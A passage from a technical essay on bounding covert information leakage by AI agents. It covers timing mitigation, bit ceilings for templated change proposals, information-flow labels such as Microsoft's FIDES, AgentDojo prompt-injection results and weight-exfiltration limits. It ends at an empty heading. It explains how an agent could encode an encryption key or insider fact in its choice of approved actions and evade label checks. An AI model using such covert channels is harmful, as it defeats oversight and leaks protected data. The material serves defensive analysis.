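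In a simple version of the scheme, the mitigator starts by predicting one output an hour. Each hour, it releases one output if any are ready and holds the rest. If nothing is ready, the prediction has failed, and the mitigator doubles the interval to two hours, then to four after another failure, and so on. An observer who knows the rule can work out the whole schedule from the times of the failures, so the timing of the outputs reveals only when those failures happened.

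The doubling makes failures rare. The first takes at least one hour, the second at least two more and the third at least four more, so j failures take at least

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(j−1) = 2^j − 1 hours.

In T hours there can therefore be at most log₂(T + 1) failures. Each can happen at no more than T different times, or not at all, so the number of schedules an observer could see is at most (T + 1) raised to the power log₂(T + 1). The leak is then at most

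(log₂(T + 1))² bits.

Over a year of 8,760 hours, this is about 172 bits, compared with 8,760 bits for hourly batches without padding. Leaking a 512-bit key through timing alone would take more than 700 years.

The mitigator causes delays, which would be long for an agent with irregular work. A quiet weekend of 60 hours would cause five failures and stretch the interval to 32 hours. Null entries would prevent the failures, but then the company might as well use a padded schedule. Askarov and colleagues show that mitigators can meet any chosen limit on leakage, with a corresponding loss of performance.

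The method suits busy services better. *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, by Zhang, Askarov and Myers, adapts it to programs that respond to requests. In their results, it increased response times by about 30% and limited the leak to 850 bits over 100,000 requests. That is less than a hundredth of a bit per request, though the total is still larger than a 512-bit key.

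A limit on total leakage also doesn't protect every secret equally. In 2024, Wei, Harris and colleagues argued that predictive mitigation gives general-purpose programs insufficient and unpredictably biased protection, because some secret inputs leak far more than others. A rare secret that causes an unusual delay may stand out even if most secrets look alike. If an agent normally has a proposal ready every hour and misses one only when the board papers mention a takeover, the first missed proposal is enough to reveal the takeover.

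## A queue of templated changes: counting the bits in approved proposals

A missed proposal that reveals a takeover uses only one bit, so a limit of 172 bits a year would not prevent it. Limits on bits are still useful, and applying them to the content of proposals takes little more than counting if the company fixes the form of the proposals in advance. The following example is invented and uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

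A company runs 64 services, such as a payment system and a customer database. An agent can read all their settings and logs, which include a 128-bit encryption key. It may propose up to ten changes a day, each applying one of 16 templates to one service, such as restarting it or raising its memory limit by one step. It can't add a comment or fill in a number. A contractor who watches for faults sees every change that takes effect, but isn't entitled to the key. Trusted software applies each day's changes together at midnight, so their timing carries no information.

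### Ten bits at a time

The agent can choose among 16 × 64 = 1,024 possible proposals, so each one can carry at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Thirteen proposals can carry 130 bits, enough for the whole key, and the thirteenth takes effect on the second night.

The contractor might not have to wait that long. After the first night he could have 100 of the key's 128 bits, which leaves 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible keys. If he has some data encrypted with the key to test them on, a computer that tries a billion keys a second would find the right one in under a third of a second.

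The company can reduce the leak by sorting each day's proposals before applying them, for example by service and then by template. Ten different proposals have 10! possible orders, so sorting removes up to 21.8 bits. The exact number of sorted lists, counting those with repeats, is the number of ways to choose ten items from 1,024 when order doesn't matter:

C(1033, 10) ≈ 2^78.3

The daily ceiling therefore falls from 100 bits to about 78. The agent could still finish leaking the key on the second night. But after the first night, 50 bits would remain unknown instead of 28, and the same computer would need up to 13 days to try every possibility. Sorting only works if the order of the changes doesn't matter, and it may matter for two changes to the same service.

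### Comments, refusals and equivalent options

Suppose the company adds a comment field for the agent to explain each change. A field of 200 characters from an alphabet of 64 can carry 1,200 bits, and the key would fit in 22 characters. A reviewer would probably reject a comment that looked like random characters. But if she would accept any of a million sensible comments, the field still adds about 20 bits and triples the ceiling for each proposal. Nobody can say exactly how many comments she would accept, so the company no longer has a reliable ceiling.

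A reviewer who rejects some proposals lowers the ceiling only slightly, if at all. If she always refuses the same half of the menu, the agent can still choose from the other 512 options, so each proposal carries 9 bits instead of 10. If she refuses half of all proposals at random, the average falls to 5 bits per proposal, but all ten could still get through on a given day, so the daily ceiling stays at 100 bits. The company also has to count submissions rather than approvals, because refusals don't limit an agent that may keep submitting until ten changes have gone through.

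Random refusals also slow honest work. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) examines a similar trade-off in a database where every user must agree to an update. One user can signal to another by refusing, and the system can hide the signal by making other users refuse at random. By the paper's formulas, if each of 15 users refuses 10% of the time, the hidden channel's capacity falls from one bit per attempt to about 0.15 bits, but an honest update then takes about five attempts on average instead of one.

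A reviewer can even raise the ceiling. If the contractor sees each proposal and the reviewer's verdict on it, there are 2,048 possible outcomes, or 11 bits. The extra bit matters if the verdict depends on a secret, such as when the reviewer rejects a routine change because she knows about a takeover.

Having a trusted program choose among equivalent options is more dependable. Suppose the 16 templates fall into four groups of four, and the templates in each group have the same useful effect. If the agent names only the group and the program picks the template, the agent has 4 × 64 = 256 choices, or 8 bits. If the services also come in sets of four identical copies and the program picks the copy, the agent has 64 choices, or 6 bits.

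| What the agent can choose | Options per proposal | Most bits a day, in the agent's order | Most bits a day, sorted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Template, service and one of a million comments | About a billion | 299 | 278 |
| Template and service | 1,024 | 100 | 78 |
| Group of templates, and service | 256 | 80 | 58 |
| Group of templates, and set of identical services | 64 | 60 | 39 |

The program must choose by a fixed rule or at random, without using anything the agent wrote. Older operating systems had a similar leak because they numbered new processes (running programs) consecutively, so one program could detect from a gap in the numbers that another had started a process. According to Gligor's guide, one of *The Rainbow Books*, this channel could carry 10 to 500 bits a second in most systems. Assigning unused numbers in random order could make the leak negligible while barely slowing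 the system.

### What a ceiling means

The ceiling of 78 bits a day is the worst case, in which every choice conveys part of the secret and the contractor knows how to read it. The actual leak may be smaller, and it is zero if the agent chooses every change on the basis of facts the contractor already knows. A company can calculate the ceiling without knowing anything about the agent's aims or abilities.

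Gligor's guide tells evaluators to measure covert channels in the same pessimistic way, as if only the sender and receiver were using the machine. Other programs can reduce a channel's speed by up to about 75%, but evaluators can't count on them to be running at the right moment. The guide also suggests adding up the rates of channels that a sender can use in parallel. Five agents with separate queues could leak five times as much as one, and any timing the contractor can observe adds to the total.

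Even an accurate figure in bits doesn't say how likely an observer is to guess a secret. *Quantitative information flow* is the study of how much a system reveals and what an observer can do with it. The traditional measure is the mutual information that Metere used to test hidden channels, also called Shannon leakage:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here X is the secret and Y is what the observer sees. H(X) is the observer's average uncertainty about X, in bits, before seeing Y, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing it. Bultan (2021) points out that the worst case may matter more than the average when assessing a program's security, in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, a lecture based on two papers by Geoffrey Smith.

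In 2009, Smith proposed measuring how much an observation helps someone who has a single guess. Let V(X) be the chance of guessing correctly beforehand, which is the probability of the likeliest secret. Let V(X|Y) be the average chance afterwards:

V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) max p(x|y)

The sum runs over everything the observer might see, and the maximum is over the possible secrets. The *min-entropy leakage* is then

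log₂ [V(X|Y) / V(X)].

The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose one agent reveals an entire 128-bit key if the key ends in three zero bits, and otherwise writes a standard comment. A second agent always reveals the same 17 bits of the key. The Shannon leakage is about 16.2 bits for the first agent and 17 bits for the second, so the second looks slightly worse. But an observer of the first agent has about a one-in-eight chance of guessing the key, while an observer of the second has a chance of 1 in 2¹¹¹. The min-entropy leakages, 125 bits for the first and 17 bits for the second, reflect this difference.

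For a system with N distinguishable outputs, neither measure can exceed log₂ N. The guessing bound takes one line to prove, because each output adds at most V(X) to the observer's chance of success:

V(X|Y) = Σ max p(x) p(y|x) ≤ N × V(X)

One proposal from the queue can therefore multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most 1,024. For a random four-digit PIN, the chance rises from 0.01% to at most 10.24%. If a cash machine allows three attempts, the thief's chance of success is at most about 31%. A second proposal could reveal the PIN completely. For the 128-bit key, one proposal raises the chance from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to at most 1 in 2¹¹⁸, which is still too low to be useful to a thief.

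### How slow is slow enough?

The best-known official limits come from the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, one of its chapters, classes more than 100 bits a second as high because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It argues that it would be odd to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as an ordinary device printed it. Channels below one bit a second are acceptable in most settings, since removing them can be very expensive. Where possible, a system should be able to record the use of any channel that could exceed one bit in ten seconds.

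One bit a second is 86,400 bits a day. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte archive would take about 250,000 years, but copying a 128-bit key would take just over two minutes. Even unsorted, the example queue carries only 100 bits a day, or about 0.0012 bits a second, which is nearly a hundred times below the rate at which the Orange Book recommends keeping records. The Orange Book wrote its limits for covert channels, not for a system's intended outputs, but an observer can use the bits from either.

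Gligor's guide says the values of 0.1 and 1 bit a second are "not justified based on any specific policy" and recommends analysing the threat in each setting. In one of its examples, a system processes 10,000 satellite images of crops, and a channel of 10,000 bits a second might be harmless because it would leak only about 18 images an hour, less than 0.2% of the total. In the other, a system creates 64-bit keys for eight-hour sessions, and a channel of 0.1 bits a second would leak a key in under 11 minutes. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits a second for that system, so that a key expires before it has leaked in full. The current American control, which CSF Tools reproduces, specifies no acceptable rate.

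A long-run rate can also be misleading because it says nothing about when the bits leave. Moskowitz and Kang describe a noiseless channel that takes one unit of time to send its first bit, two to send the second, four to send the third, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the capacity is

lim n / (2ⁿ − 1) = 0 as n grows.

Yet the channel delivers four bits without error in 15 units. A channel that sends 100 bits immediately and then only noise also has zero capacity. Predictive mitigation has a similar weakness, because its doubling intervals allow the most signalling at the start.

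Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a *small message criterion* to use alongside capacity. It specifies how long a leaked message may be, how much time it may take and how faithfully it may arrive. They left the choice of values to people who know how sensitive the data are. Fidelity matters because an incomplete message may still be enough. An attacker missing 28 bits of a key can find them by trying every combination, but almost no one could do that with 80 bits missing.

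For the example queue, the company might decide that at most 48 bits of a key may leak during its lifetime, so that at least 80 remain unknown. Replacing the key every day would not be enough, because the sorted queue can leak 78 bits a day. Limiting the agent to six proposals a day would still allow a leak of about 51 bits. A limit of five would lower the maximum to about 43 bits, which meets the criterion but halves the agent's work.

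### Why the same idea suits model weights

AI companies limit outbound data to protect model weights, and their limits are far higher than any in the Orange Book. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic argument that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, whatever method they used. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the size of the weights helps defenders, because a thief has to move so much data that the traffic may attract attention and security systems can block it.

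*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for laboratories that need protection from the most capable state attackers, proposes enforcing such a limit in hardware. The weights would stay in an isolated part of the network, and a physical device would cap the rate at which data could leave it, even if every other defence failed. The draft explicitly assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and it calls for other controls where that isn't true.

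The relevant size is that of the smallest version of the model that is still useful. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, because a thief, unlike a company serving customers, can accept a long and costly process to restore them. In the paper's model of an attack, the defender has the same chance p of catching the thief each day, so the thief's chance of success over T days is (1 − p)^T.

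Suppose a thief can use the full limit of one gigabyte a day to steal a one-terabyte model, and p, the daily chance of detection, is 1%. Stealing the uncompressed model takes 1,000 days, and the thief has a 0.004% chance of escaping detection. Compressing it 16 times cuts this to about 63 days and raises the chance to 53%. Compressing it 100 times cuts it to 10 days and raises the chance to 90%.

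The same gigabyte has room for 62.5 million different 128-bit keys. No limit that lets a model serve customers could protect a key that the model is able to send. Smaller outputs would allow stricter limits, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests exploiting how well ordinary language compresses. The most capable model would give only short answers, measured in bits, to a weaker model that writes the full text. Typed answers inside split agents work on a similar principle. The stricter limits would make stealing the weights much slower, but a few bits are still enough to reveal a small secret.

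### When one bit is enough

A thief who steals a tenth of a model's weights gains little, so limiting how many bits of the weights can leak also limits the harm. This does not hold for Schroeder de Witt's strategic sender, which uses its few bits to leak the most damaging fact it has.

Suppose a trader would make $1 million by buying shares before a takeover, but would lose $20,000 if no takeover came. If she puts the chance of a takeover at 1%, buying would lose her $9,800 on average, so she doesn't buy and makes nothing. One reliable bit from the agent lets her buy only when a takeover is coming, so she makes $10,000 on average and $1 million when a takeover happens. The earlier rule that N outputs can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most N doesn't limit how much she gains, because her expected profit started at zero.

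Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is compression, because the sender and receiver share a codebook that lets them say a lot in a few bits. He points out that classical confinement already allowed for any code. He adds a sender that decides what to keep according to the damage it will do. He also acknowledges that researchers in quantitative information flow already weigh leaks by their value to an observer. In their models, the analyst specifies what the observer values, but a strategic sender can find a damaging fact that the analyst never thought to include.

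A limit on bits still limits harm if any of Schroeder de Witt's three conditions holds: the sender is not strategic, there is no shared understanding of which fact to send, or the capacity is below the information content of the most damaging fact. The second condition is the hardest for his argument. A contractor who sees that a service has restarted learns nothing about a takeover unless he knows what a restart means. An outsider who has planted instructions can choose the meaning, but a model acting alone would need a receiver who could work it out. The evidence he cites that such meanings can be shared without prior agreement comes from language models playing coordination games, and preliminary work suggests that agents' success depends on shared material, repeated interaction and common knowledge. Those games don't show that a human contractor could interpret a list of restarts and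 memory limits, and bare templates offer few obvious meanings. Over a year, though, the contractor would see up to 3,650 changes and could compare them with events that later became public.

The condition about the sender is weaker than it looks, because a useful agent may reveal a damaging fact by doing its job. Suppose it reads that the company plans to close its Lyon office and proposes shrinking the services that only Lyon uses. The proposal is sensible and the agent isn't trying to tell anyone anything, but the contractor can guess the plan without a prearranged code because the proposal follows from it.

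Schroeder de Witt concedes that the condition about capacity is easiest to meet when the harm is spread over many bits. At 78 bits a day, copying a one-gigabyte customer database would take about 280,000 years. But a few bits may be enough to harm one customer. Picking out one person among a million takes about 20 bits, and naming one of a thousand diagnoses takes about 10 more, so three proposals could reveal a particular patient's illness.

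A channel can do harm even when its capacity is below the information in a fact, because both quantities are averages. If outsiders put the chance of a takeover at 1%, learning whether one is coming gives them about 0.081 bits of information on average. A channel that never gives a false alarm but signals a real takeover only 14% of the time has a capacity of about 0.078 bits per use. That is below 0.081, so the channel meets the condition, yet an observer who receives the alarm knows for certain that a takeover is coming. Smith found the same problem with Shannon's measure, and a company that relies on this condition should also check the worst case.

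Schroeder de Witt expects the problem to grow as models improve, because better planning and reasoning help agents find damaging facts and agree on signals. Defenders also get better tools, but in his view these mostly improve monitoring and capacity reduction, which don't necessarily limit harm. In the templated queue, a more capable agent still has only ten bits per proposal, though it could use them better.

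He suggests working on agents' incentives and on what they know in common, though he admits it is unclear how anyone would control the latter. For small secrets, a company can more simply keep them away from the agent. An agent that maintains cloud services may need to know that a key exists and when it expires, but doesn't need the key itself. The Lyon closure is harder to withhold, because an agent that doesn't know about it may keep proposing more memory for services the company is about to switch off.

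## Microsoft's labelled agents: noninterference and the approver's exception

If an agent needs to know about the Lyon closure to do its job, the company needs some other way to stop it from passing the secret on. Microsoft has been developing agents that may read such a secret but must carry a label recording who else may learn it. Software outside the model checks the label before the agent acts. An exact definition of a system that doesn't leak helps in judging how much protection this gives.

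### The two-run test

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published their definition of noninterference in 1982. It compares two runs of a system that start with the same public data and differ only in the secret. If an observer of the public side can see any difference between the runs, the secret has interfered with what the observer sees. The system satisfies noninterference if no pair of secrets ever produces such a difference.

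Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, put this into symbols. Let M₁ and M₂ be two starting states of a computer's memory, and write M₁ =ₗ M₂ if they agree on all public data. In slightly simplified notation, a program c satisfies noninterference if, for every such pair,

M₁ =ₗ M₂ implies c(M₁) ≈ₗ c(M₂)

where ≈ₗ means that the two runs look the same to someone who sees only public data. A program that copies a secret number into a public file fails the test. So does a program that writes "even" or "odd" in the file according to the secret number, although it never copies any of it. Researchers call the first kind of leak an explicit flow and the second an implicit flow.

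Goguen and Meseguer's own version deletes actions instead of changing data. As Rushby restates it, one removes the actions of users who may not influence the observer and checks that the observer would still get the same outputs. This protects what secret users do, but a secret already in the machine at the start could still leak. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* added a companion property, nonleakage, to cover that case. An agent's secrets are usually already in a log or a file, so the two-run version suits it better.

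Nobody can run the test on every possible secret, but engineers can sometimes prove the result. Rushby's theorem reduces the proof to three conditions on single steps:

- If two states look the same to the observer, they give him the same outputs.
- If two states look the same to him, they still do after the same action in both.
- An action by someone who may not influence him leaves his view unchanged.

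These conditions can hold for the software around a language model even if nobody understands the model. If an agent can write only to a buffer that the observer can't read, nothing it writes changes what the observer sees.

### Time, termination and chance

Many proofs of noninterference leave out part of what a real observer can see. A *timing-insensitive* version compares the sequence of public changes but not the time between them. A *termination-insensitive* version also treats a run that never finishes as matching any other run. Myers and colleagues give the example of a program that keeps adding one to a secret number until it reaches zero, then sets a public variable to 2. The program finishes if the secret starts at −1 but runs forever if it starts at 1, so the observer sees a 2 only in the first case. The program still satisfies termination-insensitive noninterference.

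A leak of one bit per run may be tolerable if there are few runs, but the bits can add up over many. Garby and Gordon, with David Sands, found this problem in CaMeL, another label-based agent system, which ran its checks inside an ordinary retry loop that the labels did not cover. Whether a check blocked an attempt could depend on a secret, and the loop allowed further attempts, so an entire secret could leak one bit at a time. Similarly, if an agent runs every night and an observer can see whether each run finishes, a 128-bit key could leak in 128 nights.

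Language models add the problem of chance, because a model that samples its words can write different proposals from identical inputs. The test therefore has to compare probabilities. For every proposal o and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂,

P(o | s₁) = P(o | s₂).

An agent's proposals can leak a secret even if every proposal remains possible under every secret. Purdue University's lecture slides *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels* show this with a cipher. One secret user writes a message, another supplies random bits, and the public sees the two combined. If the second user's bits are 0 with 99% probability, the public can read almost the whole message. But no message is impossible, so the system still satisfies a weaker property called nondeducibility. Similarly, an agent might put the billing calculation in a helper function in 90% of runs if a certain company appears in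 the log, and in 10% of runs otherwise. Both versions of the code are possible whether or not the company appears, but the agent's choice is strong evidence about the log.

Small differences in probability are also hard to find by testing. To distinguish a 50% chance from a 51% chance with reasonable confidence, a company would need to run the agent tens of thousands of times with each secret.

Garby and Gordon avoid the need for such tests by proving a theorem about LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for agents. Every value in LLMbda carries a label, and every answer from the model inherits the labels of the conversation so far. They proved termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference for all programs in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and verified the proof with the proof checker Lean. The interpreter that calls the model is part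 of the same Lean project, so the theorem covers the software that actually runs.

### How Microsoft's labels combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that attaches two labels to each piece of data. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether it comes from a trusted source. When an agent combines several pieces, FIDES labels the result as readable only by people on every list, and as untrusted if any piece is untrusted.

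FIDES can't tell which parts of a conversation influenced the model's latest answer, so it gives the answer the combined label of everything the model has read. Before the agent uses a tool, a policy engine checks two rules. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced the request. Data that only the people in S may read can go to a channel with readers R only if

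R ⊆ S,

that is, if everyone who will see the data is allowed to.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, published in June 2026, illustrates the second rule with an office mailbox. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't authorised to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label

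{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent therefore can't reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have sent the reply automatically.

Like GitHub Next's label rule, this one applies regardless of a message's content. It blocks even a thank-you to Priya, because she isn't entitled to read Marco's email. After reading just two messages, the agent can't answer either on its own.

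FIDES reduces this problem by hiding data from the model. If a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation has, FIDES can store it in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, so the conversation keeps its old label. To learn something about the contents, the model can query a separate, isolated model.

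The June 2026 prototypes bring these ideas to software that developers already use:

- **GitHub Copilot CLI**, a coding assistant for the command line, keeps one label for the whole conversation and updates it after each tool result. The feature is experimental and has policies for only some of GitHub's tools.
- **Microsoft Agent Framework**, a toolkit for building agents, puts untrusted data into variables. Developers decide whether a policy violation blocks an action or sends it to a person for review.
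- **The Model Context Protocol** already has metadata fields, which Microsoft uses to carry labels between agents and tools. A gateway can add labels for tools that don't supply their own.

GitHub's server for the protocol now offers labels too. It marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Under Microsoft's policy, an agent that has read both a stranger's issue and a private file can't post in public, which would have prevented the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025. But if a company copies customers' complaints into a private repository, the server labels them as trusted, even if one contains planted instructions.

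### What the FIDES theorem guarantees

Costa and colleagues show that their method can enforce a property called *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. Consider one path that an agent might take, meaning a fixed series of tool calls. Let g be the effect of that path on stored data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for any two starting states d₁ and d₂,

d₁ =ₗ d₂ implies g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

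If the agent follows the same path in both cases, the public results must be the same even if the secrets differ. The property doesn't restrict how secrets affect which path the agent takes.

Suppose the first bit of an encryption key decides whether an agent calls a tool that restarts the payment service or one that restarts the customer database. Each path does the same thing whatever the key is, so both satisfy explicit secrecy. A contractor who sees which service restarted still learns the bit. The theorem therefore doesn't protect against leaks in which the agent's choice between acceptable actions reveals the secret, which accurate displays and rewriting software also fail to stop.

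Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They rejected full noninterference because it would essentially forbid an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading something secret. Their proof also leaves out timing and the size of network messages. It assumes a deterministic model, so it doesn't directly cover one that samples its words. Their threat model treats the language model and the user's instructions as trusted. Garby and Gordon credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem for its fixed agent loop, but Costa and colleagues describe their confidentiality guarantee as explicit secrecy.

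Implicit flows also cause trouble in tests. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with the paper's own tracking system, NeuroTaint. In 40 scenarios where data affected an agent's later actions without being copied into them, FIDES missed 23 of the flows and NeuroTaint missed 3. Of 140 scenarios with no real flow, FIDES raised a false alarm in 94 and NeuroTaint in 1. NeuroTaint's designers published the comparison, so it may favour their system, but it suggests that coarse labels can miss real flows and also raise false alarms.

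### What AgentDojo measures

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the chat service Slack. It has 97 tasks from honest users and 36 from attackers, who hide instructions in data that the agent reads. Its measures include how often attacks succeed and how many of the users' tasks the agent completes.

Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent running on GPT-4o. With checks, none succeeded against the basic agent or FIDES. That count excludes 20 cases for the basic agent and 3 for FIDES that the benchmark scored as successful attacks but Costa and colleagues judged harmless or misclassified.

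Security made the agents complete substantially fewer tasks, but FIDES reduced this loss in three of the four settings. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, without checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
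| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with checks. FIDES did worse in the travel setting because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16.

The perfect security score partly reflects how Costa and colleagues labelled the data. They marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the policy engine's labels relied on advance knowledge of where attacks could come from. A real company would have to guess where to apply those labels. The benchmark measures resistance to planted instructions and wasn't designed to detect a model that reveals a secret through its choice of action.

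Garby and Gordon's agent was tested only on the banking tasks, where it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed.

### The approver's exception

An approval gate must break noninterference to let through useful work that depends on secrets. Each such approval, like that of the overnight billing fix, is a declassification. The developer could avoid declassifying anything only by making the same decision about the public code whatever the log contained, for example by rejecting every proposal.

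Rushby's 1992 report gives a formal treatment of such exceptions. A policy lists which parties may influence which others directly. In the usual kind of policy, influence passes along the chain, so if the agent may influence the approver and the approver may influence the public, then the agent may influence the public. In an *intransitive* policy, it doesn't:

agent → approver → public, but not agent → public.

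The system would fail the original test even if the approver had done everything properly, because deleting all the agent's actions would change the public code. Rushby adopts a definition by J. T. Haigh and W. D. Young under which an action by the agent may influence the public only if the approver acts later.

Suppose the agent writes proposals A and B, the approver accepts A, and the agent then writes proposal C. The test keeps A, B and the approval, and deletes C. The system passes if the public would see the same thing with or without C.

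This property is useful because it rules out every leak that bypasses the approver. GitHub's workflows would violate it if they published an agent's pull request before a developer had approved it, or let strangers download unapproved proposals. The software around the model can also enforce the property, so nobody has to trust the model.

But the definition allows an approval to release more than the approved proposal. The approver accepted only A, but the public may also learn about B because it was proposed before the approval. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages but must send their address headers through an unencrypted bypass. The policy requires all information to pass through either the encryption unit or the bypass. A bypass that let whole messages through would comply, and Rushby notes that specifying what these components must do is a separate problem.

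### Who controls the release

If an attacker can influence a release, it may not be the one the approver intended, even though it passed through her. *Robust declassification* requires that an attacker cannot affect whether the system releases information or what it releases. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced the idea, and Myers and colleagues later adapted it to ordinary programs.

Their definition compares attacks. Let c[a] be a program running under attack a. If someone using attack a can't distinguish two secrets, then no other attack a′ may let them do so:

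c[a](M₁) ≈ₗ c[a](M₂) implies c[a′](M₁) ≈ₗ c[a′](M₂).

An attacker who interferes therefore learns no more than one who only watches. GitLost fails this test, because the public would have learned nothing about the private README if the stranger had posted a harmless issue.

To enforce the property, Myers and colleagues let a program declassify data only if the data is trusted and untrusted data could not have affected whether the program reached that step. Taken literally, this would rule out the billing fix, because a customer's complaint prompted it. They therefore also allow *endorsement*, which means explicitly marking a piece of untrusted data as trusted. A developer who reads the complaint and confirms the bug is endorsing the complaint.

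Microsoft's example policy for posting messages in Teams, its workplace chat service, follows this approach. It applies three rules in order:

1. If nothing untrusted has influenced the request, allow the message.
2. Otherwise, allow it if every member of the channel may read the content.
3. Otherwise, ask the user, and identify the people who would gain access.

The policy resists prompt injection because an outsider's text makes the conversation untrusted, so the second and third rules apply. But it doesn't stop a model from leaking secrets on its own initiative. Suppose an agent has read board papers that are labelled trusted but that only directors may read. If it posts them in a company-wide channel, the first rule allows the message without checking who is in the channel.

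The same could happen by mistake. Costa and colleagues argue that a release from a trusted context can be assumed to be intentional. That assumption is reasonable if a person chose to release the information, but much less so if a model did. Microsoft itself warns that anything an agent can do in response to a prompt could also happen through a model's mistake. If Priya's and Marco's emails both counted as trusted, the Teams policy would let the agent send Marco the sales figures. A company that worries about this can delete the first rule and accept more requests for approval.

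It could also label everything the model writes as untrusted. Robust declassification would then forbid any release until a reviewer had endorsed the model's choice, so the guarantee would depend on how well the reviewer understood the proposal.

In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) replace the division into trusted and untrusted with a list of the people who influenced each action. Their system allows an action only if everyone on the list has permission to perform it. If Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record using a report by Ben, both need permission to update the record. They prove that no action can exceed the authority of anyone who influenced it, provided that the system checks every action, records every influence accurately, and meets several other conditions. The proof holds even if the model behaves as badly as possible. However, it covers only permission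 to act, so a model can still send a signal by choosing between two changes that Ava and Ben are both allowed to make.

Neither intransitive noninterference nor robust declassification limits how much information an approval can release. Suppose an agent that no outsider has influenced proposes publishing the whole customer log, and a developer approves it. The release satisfies both properties because it went through the approver and no attacker steered it. Myers and colleagues say that robustness was never meant to be a complete test of whether a release is secure.

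### When a release is unavoidable

How much has to be released depends on the task. Let G(s) be the set of good proposals when the secret is s. If some proposal is in G(s) for every s, the agent can satisfy noninterference by always making that proposal. If no such proposal exists, an agent that always makes good proposals must sometimes let the secret affect them.

Suppose a public notice reports a flaw in a software library, and the agent's job is to propose an upgrade. The right upgrade does not depend on what the customer log contains, so the company can run this task in a fresh conversation without access to the log. The proposal will then reveal nothing about the log.

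In the office closure example, by contrast, suppose the company might close Lyon, close Madrid or close neither. The cheapest proposals are to shrink Lyon's services, shrink Madrid's, or leave everything as it is. An agent that always picks the cheapest one reveals which plan is true, leaking up to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. But if the company is willing to leave all the services unchanged until it announces its decision, the agent can propose that under all three plans and leak nothing. If the unused capacity costs $2,000 a month and the announcement is three months away, secrecy costs $6,000, which managers can weigh against the harm from an early leak.

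Costa and colleagues draw a similar distinction, but for all data, not only secrets. They call a task *data independent* if the same series of actions completes it whatever the agent's tools return. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks are data dependent, compared with about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. These figures don't show how often noninterference is attainable, because a data-independent task may still release data. For example, forwarding three emails takes the same steps whatever they contain, but it discloses their contents to the recipient.

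The billing fix unavoidably tells the public that the company noticed a rounding error. The release can be that small, but the proposal has room for much more, including who complained, which the public doesn't need to know.

### Label creep

Strict labels work poorly for an agent that reads many documents, because each document can only remove people from the list of permitted readers. Researchers call this *label creep*. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and each document is open to a randomly chosen half of them. After the agent reads one document, about 50 people may read what it writes. After seven, the average is 100/2⁷, or less than one.

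Agents that pass messages to one another spread the strict labels further. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a simulator to vary the number of agents in a system, how they are connected and which tools each one gets. Some features of the network predicted the loss of usefulness with a rank correlation of up to 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. Better layouts reduced the loss but could not eliminate it, so the study concludes that such systems also need a way to declassify data.

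Strict labels also conflicted with usability in older secure systems. The Purdue slides quote the computer scientist Dorothy Denning on SeaView, a 1980s database model that sometimes stored several versions of the same entry at different levels of secrecy. By 1987, Denning was convinced she would never want to use a system based on it.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with graded ones that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. If a customer log barely affected a proposal, the proposal might not need the log's label.

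### Measuring the flow

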